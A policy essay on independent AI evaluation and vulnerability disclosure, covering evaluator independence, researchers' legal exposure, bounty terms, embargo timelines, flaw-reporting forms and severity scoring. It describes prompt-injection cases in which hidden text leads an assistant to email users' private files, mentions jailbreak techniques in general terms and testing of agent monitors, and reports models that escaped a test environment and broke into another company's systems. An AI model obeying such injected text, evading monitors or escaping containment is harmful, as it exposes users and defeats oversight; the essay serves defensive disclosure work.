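*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have only tested models through a programming interface. But in March this year, one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into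 the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The first results show the value of this access and its limits for readers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the extent of the redactions and share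 its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

That makes the auditor's independence more important. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. The standard prohibits the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest and publish its policies on conflicts of interest and on disclosing the vulnerabilities it finds. For evaluators who work inside a company, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also requires access equal to that of senior risk staff, protection from retaliation, and a ban on payment that depends on the findings.

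*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a job or have an offer of one. Bak-Coleman points to METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. This criticism is persuasive, and a similar look-back period would be easy to add.

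Evaluators' financial independence is harder to secure. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Publishing these figures lets readers discount Transluce's findings, but it doesn't reduce Transluce's dependence on the donors.

### What a duty to test can require

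Nobody can prove that a model is free of flaws, so a law requiring such proof would force developers either to stop releasing models or to sign statements they could not support. A law could instead require developers to search for flaws, and an outsider could check whether they had done so.

A duty to test a model would have to specify how broad the search for flaws must be. A developer could be required to record which version it tested, how it chose the inputs, which languages and uses it left out, how long skilled attackers tried, and what access they had. It could also be required to report how often its auditors find planted flaws. Others can check a specific claim, such as "no failures in 10,000 requests drawn from last month's traffic," and later hold it against the developer, which they cannot do with a vague claim like "extensively tested."

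Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses the risk of models secretly working against their developers. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Illinois's law SB 315 takes a related approach. As Charnock and colleagues note, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is much more achievable than certifying the model.

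The search for vulnerabilities also has to continue after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software and users' habits change. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

Monitoring also has a statistical advantage because it samples real use. If a service with 100 million uses a day checked 10,000 of them at random every day and found no failures in 30 days, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to 0.001%, or at most about 1,000 failures a day. This assumes that the model did not change during the month and that the reviewers recognised every failure. The developer of an open-weight model cannot sample all use this way because copies run on other people's machines, so it must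 rely far more on what it finds before release.

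## The terms on which outsiders may test and publish

METR examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems by agreement with the companies. Most other outsiders have only an ordinary customer account and the terms they accepted when they opened it. Before testing, they need to know whether they could lose the account or be sued. If they find a vulnerability, they also need to know what they must sign to be paid for it and how long they must keep it confidential.

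### Legal exposure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, so someone who asks a chatbot for nerve-agent instructions to see whether it refuses is probably breaking the rules. Longpre and Appel add that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws. A script that sends a model 10,000 prompts might fall under either prohibition. Since measuring a low failure rate takes thousands of prompts, careful researchers may be more likely to breach these terms than casual ones.

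The easiest penalty for a company to impose is closing a researcher's account, which doesn't require going to court and ends any unfinished study of a hosted model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws.

Prosecution is a less likely but more serious danger. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. In 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Act for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry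 framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

HackerOne defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. A researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks other customers' data clearly fits that definition. One who measures how often a companion chatbot encourages delusions may not, because that behavior may not count as a security flaw, although the second study is less likely to harm anyone. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research restricts only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

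Copyright law creates a similar problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Good-faith security research has an exemption. HackerOne cites calls to extend the exemption to AI research, and notes that the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Copyright Office to cover AI safety.

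### Which safe harbours exist

A company can remove some of this risk by promising not to sue. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 includes this promise for researchers who "in our sole determination" make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from the programme but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains the same promise and excludes adversarial testing of its models, but welcomes reports of jailbreaks.

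Anthropic invites people to send it jailbreaks without clearly protecting the work needed to find them. The company seems unlikely to sue someone who emailed it a jailbreak in good faith, but a university lawyer deciding whether to approve a study has to go by the written terms. Anthropic's promise covers only legal action and does not mention closing accounts.

HackerOne launched a standard promise to address this gap, the AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. It covers people who probe a model's behaviour, look for unintended outputs or try to bypass safety measures. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it commit not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research. HackerOne also argues that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's "sole determination"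 wording reserves the judgment of good faith for the company.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default in new programmes, but each company must opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not change what a programme accepts, so a company could display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks from its bounty.

Governments have offered researchers less protection. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states, four of which are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

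The review covers people who use a model to test another system, such as a company's network. Its main concern is that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, while most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the user has permission. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that developers already refused such requests before legislators drafted the bills. The review does not settle how the bills treat people who test the model itself, but requests from someone testing its safeguards look just like an attacker's, so stricter enforcement could easily affect both.

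Connecticut comes closest to distinguishing testing from attack. Its law defines a cyberattack as access that lacks or exceeds authorisation and damages data or a system. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, although the developer can still treat it as misuse.

Longpre and Appel want developers to commit to taking no legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke the company's published testing rules. Requiring evidence would be a considerable improvement on the sole-determination clause. Transluce tries to give developers a reason to offer such protection. It may publish findings without first notifying a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. An established evaluator can make that threat credibly, but a graduate student testing the same developer's model would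 take a much larger risk.

### What bounties pay, and what they forbid

Researchers can also get permission by joining a private programme, which usually requires secrecy. OpenAI (2026) turned its temporary biological bounty into an ongoing private one in July and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the terms OpenAI published in April for the temporary bounty, the NDA covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

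Rewards for reporting model flaws are smaller than those for the worst ordinary security holes. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000, before bonuses, for exceptional critical findings. In November OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average. OpenAI separately vets and commissions a network of outside testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

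Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic reviews applications on a rolling basis and gives participants free access to a version of its latest model for authorised testing. It grades the answers against an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely for safety research, model development and related purposes.

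In 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for cyberattack jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, when it made the model available again after the US government had suspended access. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, whereas Anthropic's programme for biological jailbreaks pays researchers but restricts what they can disclose.

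Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure. An alleged cyber jailbreak had led to the suspension, so Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it could handle such reports openly. That is plausible, but the subject matter also differs. Anthropic classes much of what its cyber safeguards block as "dual use", meaning defenders need it too. A network engineer who learns of an attack can often act on it, while hardly anyone can act on a warning that a model will explain how to grow a pathogen.

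### The argument over secrecy

There is a good case for keeping a working jailbreak secret, because anyone who reads it can use it immediately, often without technical skill, and possibly on other companies' models as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, citing reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. They consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has fixed it.

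They object to secrecy that never ends. Someone who found a software flaw traditionally kept it quiet for a few months and could still tell other affected parties privately. Under the current NDAs for weapons-related jailbreaks, it is unclear whether someone who finds a method that works on several companies' models may tell the second company. Neither governments nor the public learn how common such jailbreaks are or how quickly companies fix them. The companies also grade the reports themselves and have an incentive to understate a failure.

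Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information on biological threats, and the company's bounty policy gives an email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far in claiming that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to send a weapons-related jailbreak safely. But the reporting page mentions neither payment nor a promise not to sue. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, yet still finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings and decide on their own when to fix them.

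Requiring permanent secrecy can also discourage people from reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Hacker News users objecting to the terms of OpenAI's biological bounty, and one potential participant who was reluctant to sign them. They say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X. A few forum comments are weak evidence of how skilled testers behave, but a company that wants reports should probably worry about any term that deters the most careful testers.

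They propose a narrower NDA that would cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could notify governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. This seems broadly right for most jailbreaks, since the dangerous part of a report is usually the method or the harmful output, and the public can learn that a safeguard failed without seeing either.

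### How long a finder should wait

Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, set the best-known disclosure deadline in software. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details. If the vendor finishes in time, users get another 30 days to install the patch. Other organisations have chosen different periods, including Anthropic in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and OpenAI in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

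| Who publishes | What the rule covers | Usual wait after reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Flaws it finds in software | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw |
| CERT/CC | Software flaws that others report to it | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Flaws it finds in other people's software | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45; 7 if attackers are using the flaw |
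| OpenAI | Flaws it finds in other people's software | No fixed period |
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in public AI systems | Generally at most 60 days |
| Transluce | Behavioural flaws | Decided case by case |

Anthropic's current limit is 90 days. It gives two reasons for the cut: AI can now help write fixes, and other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same bug. Its announcement gives no figure for rediscovery, but hypothetical rates show the effect. If others have a 5% chance of finding a flaw each month, the flaw has an 86% chance of staying private for three months (0.95³). At 30% a month, it has a 34% chance of staying private for three months and a 70% chance for one month.

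A recent case supports both Anthropic's reasoning and the worry that 30 days is too short. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The security firm Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. But the response took two months. Anthropic allows more time for software that is hard to update, and it admits that some serious flaws it reported remain unpublished past its existing 90-day deadline. OpenAI is now asking software maintainers and researchers how long these periods should be.

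Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to flaws in its own products. Outsiders who report those flaws under its bounty policy must wait for written confirmation before publishing them. Anthropic writes that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no date after which they may publish without an answer. Since Anthropic gives other people's engineers 30 days, it could reasonably accept some limit for itself.

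### When retraining takes longer than the embargo

A software embargo allows time for the developer to write a patch and for customers to install it. The developer of a hosted model can skip most of the installation time because it can update the model for everyone. Developing the fix may take much longer, however, if it requires retraining.

For many jailbreaks, the embargo could end before retraining is complete, because a developer can often put a filter in front of the model first. The embargo could then end once the filter stops the attack and reasonable variations on it. If it ended as soon as the filter blocked the exact prompt in the report, publishing the method would help attackers find variations that still work.

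Some flaws have no adequate temporary fix. Waiting indefinitely for retraining would let the developer delay publication by working slowly, and the chance of someone else finding the flaw would grow every month. Publishing everything on day 60 would give attackers a method that still worked. Transluce allows a longer wait by mutual agreement if the developer shows a good-faith effort to fix the problem, which at least makes the developer account for the delay. Longpre and Appel would have an independent coordination centre decide on extensions.

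Setting separate dates for publishing different pieces of information would help. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Google Project Zero publishes the vendor's name, the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. An AI evaluator could announce early that a model's biological safeguards had failed, publish the severity and the developer's progress at a fixed deadline, and withhold the method until it no longer worked on any major model.

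Early notice also helps attackers, because it shows them where to look. OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability. The problem is worse for a jailbreak whose whole method fits in a sentence. Once people know that phrasing a request as a poem works, for example, they hardly need the original poem. The early notice would therefore have to name the safeguard that failed and leave out the technique.

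### When early publication protects users

The case for delaying publication is much weaker when a flaw can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose an evaluator finds that a popular chatbot encourages users' delusions, and the developer expects retraining to take four months. Withholding the finding until then would mainly protect the developer's sales. Publishing it would give criminals almost nothing, and would allow users to stop relying on the chatbot for emotional support and a company that has built a counselling app on it to switch to another model.

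Transluce's case-by-case rule allows immediate publication here. A few days' notice would usually still be sensible, since the developer may be able to show that the evaluator tested an old version or chose unrepresentative conversations. The notice is for checking the finding, so the evaluator need not wait for a fix.

Deciding when to publish an exploitable flaw is harder when a warning would also help users protect themselves. If hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent send out its user's private files, a warning would let users disconnect the agent from their files but also tell attackers what to try. A short embargo makes sense while the developer can switch off the feature or block the attack. Once attackers are using the flaw, secrecy mostly keeps victims from protecting themselves. Google Project Zero and Anthropic cut their deadlines to seven days in that situation. Under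 its plan, OpenAI would reconsider the timetable if a flaw leaks, attackers exploit it or a stalled fix increases the risk.

SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply when he reported his chemical-weapons jailbreak. Publishing the prompt might have forced a fix, but it would also have given the prompt to anyone who wanted such a weapon. When Anthropic reports a vulnerability in other people's software and gets no answer, it aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days. In the same situation, OpenAI may share the information with government agencies or coordinators without the vendor's consent. Someone who reports a dangerous jailbreak and gets no reply needs the same option, which requires a coordinator or agency willing to take the report.

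## Writing a report and getting it to everyone affected

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI assistant will email a user's private files to a stranger if it reads a document containing a certain hidden instruction. To get the flaw fixed, she has to describe it well enough for an engineer she has never met to find it. If other companies' assistants have the same weakness, those companies need the description too.

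### What a usable report contains

| Item | What to include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version name, and the date and time of each test | The developer may have changed the model since |
| Access route | The developer's website, its programming interface, or another company's product | Each route can have its own system prompt and filters |
| Settings | Any system prompt the finder wrote, the tools switched on, the randomness setting | The same weights can behave differently under other settings |
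| Prompts and outputs | The full text in order, any files used, and a link to the session | The developer can find the session in its logs |
| Success rate | The number of tries and the number that went wrong | A single bad output may be a rare accident |
| Likely harm | Who could be hurt, how badly, and any harm that has already happened | The developer has to decide which reports to handle first |
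| Other models | Every other model tried, including those that resisted | Other companies may need a warning |
| Publication plans | What is already public, and what the finder will publish and when | The developer needs to know how long it has |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it, and where the reporter is, since laws differ by location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

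The engineer can use the success rate to decide how many times to try to reproduce the problem. If the hidden instruction worked in 12 of 50 tries, the true rate is probably between 14% and 37%. At the observed rate of 24%, an engineer who tries it three times has a 44% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might close the report if it didn't include the success rate.

Harm is harder to estimate. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted separate ratings for harm to one person and harm to society, because flattery or subtle misinformation that looks trivial in one conversation can be serious across millions. They also doubted that outsiders could usually tell whether training data or a system prompt had caused a problem, so a finder should label any explanation of the cause as a guess.

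Results from other models can change what a finding means. A reported cyber jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, every other model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but a finder can run the same comparison before filing a report.

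People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that publication plans are critical for deciding what to handle first. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether a flaw was public or soon would be. Anthropic requests this information in its written policy but not in its form, so a finder who reads only the form may leave it out.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. AI developers run four (one each at Anthropic and Google, two at OpenAI), and three belong to the security organisations CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The other five come from groups that collect reports of AI flaws or incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them at AI developers.

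Only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, required answers in at least 18 fields.

The study identified five problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know that the developers' channels existed, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
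- It was often unclear which flaws a system accepted, and the systems sorted flaws into incompatible categories.
- The forms collected different information and often missed details that recipients needed.
- Organisations seldom passed reports on, and there was little evidence that developers shared them with competitors.
- Few systems gave any guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess.

Coordination is probably less common than the count of eight suggests, because a system qualified if its operator had a process for sharing reports, however rarely the operator used it. Anthropic's system is one of the eight, yet in its policy the company tells anyone whose finding affects several AI services to send each organisation a separate report.

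### From three questions to many recipients

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced a working demo of FLARE-AI, their team's free, open-source form for reporting AI flaws, on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. The first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The hidden instruction has harmed nobody yet, but a thief could use it, so it is classed as a vulnerability. Later questions depend on the type, so someone reporting flattery does not have to describe an attacker's methods.

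The report form has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. The longest version has 30 fields, and the optional ones include the steps to reproduce the flaw, the success rate and the publication plans. Having few required fields makes filing easy, but a reporter who fills in only those six may leave out most of what an engineer needs.

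FLARE-AI turns the answers into a JSON-LD file, a text format with standard labels that other programs can read. A developer's software can then sort reports by model or type of harm without anyone retyping them, but the labels have to be right. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues published, the system field lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the description is mostly about weights extracted from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Anyone searching the system field for those two models would miss the report.

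The finder can download the file and send it herself, or let FLARE-AI deliver it. Based on her answers, FLARE-AI suggests recipients such as the model's developer, a coordinator and an incident database. She chooses among them. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through FLARE-AI.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the wording and missing options that caused trouble. These tests provide useful evidence about whether people can complete the form, but Longpre and colleagues report no comparison with existing forms and leave the effects on reporting rates, sorting and coordination to future research.

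FLARE-AI has seen some adoption since its launch. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, it now connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerability reports. CERT/CC staff can then treat an AI flaw like a software flaw and issue a CVE identifier, though this would suit the hidden instruction example better than the flattery example. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to engage. Neither the launch announcement nor the university's article gives the number of reports delivered.

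Making reports easier to file could also add to recipients' workload. People who handle software flaws already find their workload hard to sustain, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), and a worthless report sent to 12 organisations wastes time at all of them. Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI expected large numbers of near-identical jailbreak reports, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for exact copies.

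### Evidence that is illegal to possess

Someone who finds that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may break the law by keeping the evidence or sending it to the developer, even with good intentions. The usual advice to repeat a test and measure its success rate does not apply, because generating the images again could be a further offence.

Longpre and colleagues credit only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, with guidance on abuse material, although Google directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. If a reporter answers "yes" to FLARE-AI's question about abuse material, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

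Child-safety organisations recommended two separate reports. In the first, the finder would send the prompts and images to a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following that body's instructions. The second would go to FLARE-AI and name the model and the risk, with no sensitive material. Some experts wanted to remove free-text boxes from the second report, because even a detailed description might count as distributing illegal content.

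FLARE-AI takes the stricter approach and blocks these reports. This protects finders, but the developer may not learn from FLARE-AI that its model has the problem. The two-track design seems better if lawyers can agree on the wording, because a developer could start its own investigation with little more than a model name and a warning.

### One flaw, three developers, a cloud host and an insurer

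Suppose the hidden instruction works on assistants from three developers, A, B and C. B also sells its model through a cloud host, and an insurer uses the host's copy to read claim documents and email customers.

The researcher found the flaw in A's assistant and may never test the others, in which case she won't know whether to report it to their developers. If she does test them, she has to find the right address at each company. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If she reports only to A, it might block the instruction within a week, but it has little commercial reason to warn its rivals. If she joined a private bounty programme, a secrecy agreement may stop her from warning them herself.

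Some developers do have a channel for such warnings. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share jailbreaks, among other things. A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its safeguards or test its systems. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

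If A and B are members of the Forum, A can warn B, although the agreement is voluntary. C gets no warning this way if it is not a member, and neither SpaceXAI nor any of the Chinese developers is. The Forum deliberately limits sharing to the most serious risks, so members would probably not use it to share a finding about flattery. It also argues that companies will share less if doing so obliges them to report to a government.

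Outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the information has supported their efforts to make models safer, but the update gives no numbers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. Attackers would learn almost nothing from an annual count of the flaws shared. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers.

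*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, has drafted plans for a second channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations promptly, and prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings. But the alliance launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026). Unless the two groups exchange reports, one could remain unaware of a flaw the other knows about.

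Suppose the warning does reach B, and B adds a filter to its own website and programming interface. The insurer is still exposed if the cloud host runs B's model without that filter. B may not know that the insurer is using its model. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build models into products without the public's knowledge, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a report. If someone told the insurer about the problem, it could probably protect itself in an afternoon by switching off the assistant's ability to send email.

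### A centre to coordinate disclosure

Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025 that an AI Disclosure Coordination Center take over notifying people. It would receive standard reports and route them to everyone with a part in the fix, including data suppliers, developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would also decide how long to wait before publication. In the example, the centre could tell A, B, C and the cloud host on the same day and ask the host to warn its customers.

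After FLARE-AI delivers a report, somebody still has to check the claim, notice that C has not replied, and persuade A not to announce its fix while B's users are exposed. CERT/CC already does this work for software, and its link to FLARE-AI makes it the obvious candidate to do more of it for models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give a similar body more to do. Their clearinghouse would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade the reports on a common scale, and notify governments and affected developers at the same time. It would also host shared data for training filters and pay finders from a fund that the developers support. To help customers choose a model, it would publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them. But a clearinghouse that needs the developers' money may hesitate to embarrass them, and without legal powers, it could do no more than publish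 if a company ignored a report.

Any such centre would also be an attractive target for attackers because it would hold a collection of unfixed flaws, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. A jailbreak stolen from it could stay useful for months if the lasting fix is retraining.

FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but every recipient still has a copy. As a made-up example, if each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking a report, sending it to five would carry about a 10% chance of a leak, and sending it to 30 about 45%. A coordinator should therefore not send everyone the full report. FLARE-AI is designed to give developers the technical details and incident databases only the public information. The same approach would work further down the chain. B needs the hidden instruction to build and test a fix, while the insurer needs to know only that it should switch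 off its assistant's email until B has one.

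## Reproducing a report and grading its severity

When the report on the hidden instruction reaches developer B, an engineer there has to confirm the flaw and decide how urgently to fix it. One failed attempt to reproduce the flaw may be very weak evidence against the report, because a model can respond differently to the same input, whereas ordinary software usually does the same thing each time.

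### A flaw that appears in 3 tries out of 20

The instruction worked on A's assistant in 12 of 50 tries. Suppose it worked on B's in only 3 of 20. The best estimate of the success rate on B's is 15%, but the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% range of roughly 5% to 36%.

B's engineer tries the instruction five times, and it fails each time. If the true success rate is 15%, the chance of five failures is 44% (0.85⁵). At a rate of 5% the chance is 77%, and even at 36% it is 11%. Five failures are therefore almost no evidence against the report.

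The engineer needs 19 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once if it truly occurs 15% of the time, and 59 if it occurs 5% of the time. A script can run 59 tries quickly, so most of the work is checking the results.

If all 59 tries are clean, the rate under the engineer's conditions is probably below 5%. But the researcher saw three successes in 20 tries. If both people had tested the same system, all three would have fallen among her tries only about 1.4% of the time. The engineer should suspect that the conditions differed, perhaps because B had updated the model or because the researcher used a route without one of B's filters. The session link and version name in her report would help settle this.

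The finder may also have been lucky. Someone who tests 100 instructions 20 times each, all with a true success rate of 5%, will on average see three or more successes for seven or eight of them, and will naturally report those. Reported rates therefore tend to be too high, so a developer should measure the rate again from its own tries alone.

"Not reproducible" is a poor reason to close a report unless the developer also states how many times it tried, on which version and with which settings. The finder can check a result such as "no successes in 59 tries on the current version". That result does not rule out a success rate of, say, 4%, or settle whether such a rate matters. If an attacker sent the document to 10,000 people who use B's assistant, a 4% rate would expose about 400 of them.

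Bounty rules can be stricter. OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, so one that works 15% of the time would earn nothing. The threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, and a developer can still fix flaws it does not pay for. But OpenAI's announcement does not specify the number of tries, and whether an attack near the threshold qualifies depends partly on luck. An attack with a true success rate of 60% has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten tries.

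When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report it received, provided that it can fully reproduce the problem. That rule is reasonable for the infrastructure and code that its bug bounty covers. If a company applied it to intermittent model behaviour, the first finder could lose the reward because the behaviour happened not to appear in five tries.

### Why CVSS fits poorly

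For ordinary software, developers usually start with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale on which the React flaw scored 10. CVSS works reasonably well for the hidden instruction too, because emailing private files to a stranger is a loss of confidentiality. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* describes a confidentiality score that rises with the loss to the system.

A jailbreak may produce instructions for a nerve agent without exposing private data, altering records or stopping a server. The CVSS formula would then give it a score of zero, because no system has suffered a loss. A grader could count the model's failure to refuse as a loss of integrity, but then writing an insult and giving instructions for a weapon would involve much the same kind of loss.

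The basic CVSS score also describes qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments", according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* specification from FIRST, which maintains CVSS. Optional metrics cover changing threats and a particular user's systems. A jailbreak's danger depends heavily on both, since the same technique is more dangerous when the model is more capable or controls more tools.

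Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, used three language models to score 56 published attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems, and reviewed the models' reasoning. The scores varied little, even though the attacks ranged from jailbreaks to model theft. Systems with more general factors separated the attacks better than systems with rigid categories, such as CVSS. Averaging the three models' scores would have smoothed out some differences, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the problem with the nerve-agent example.

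Even the severity of conventional flaws can be disputed. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which tested language models on bug bounty reports, includes a case in which reading a single metric differently moved the CVSS score by up to 1.4 points. That can be enough to change the severity level. In one instance, the report did not state who called the faulty function, and some models interpreted the omission differently from the agreed score.

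### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, after a reported jailbreak had led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations powerful models for cyber defence.

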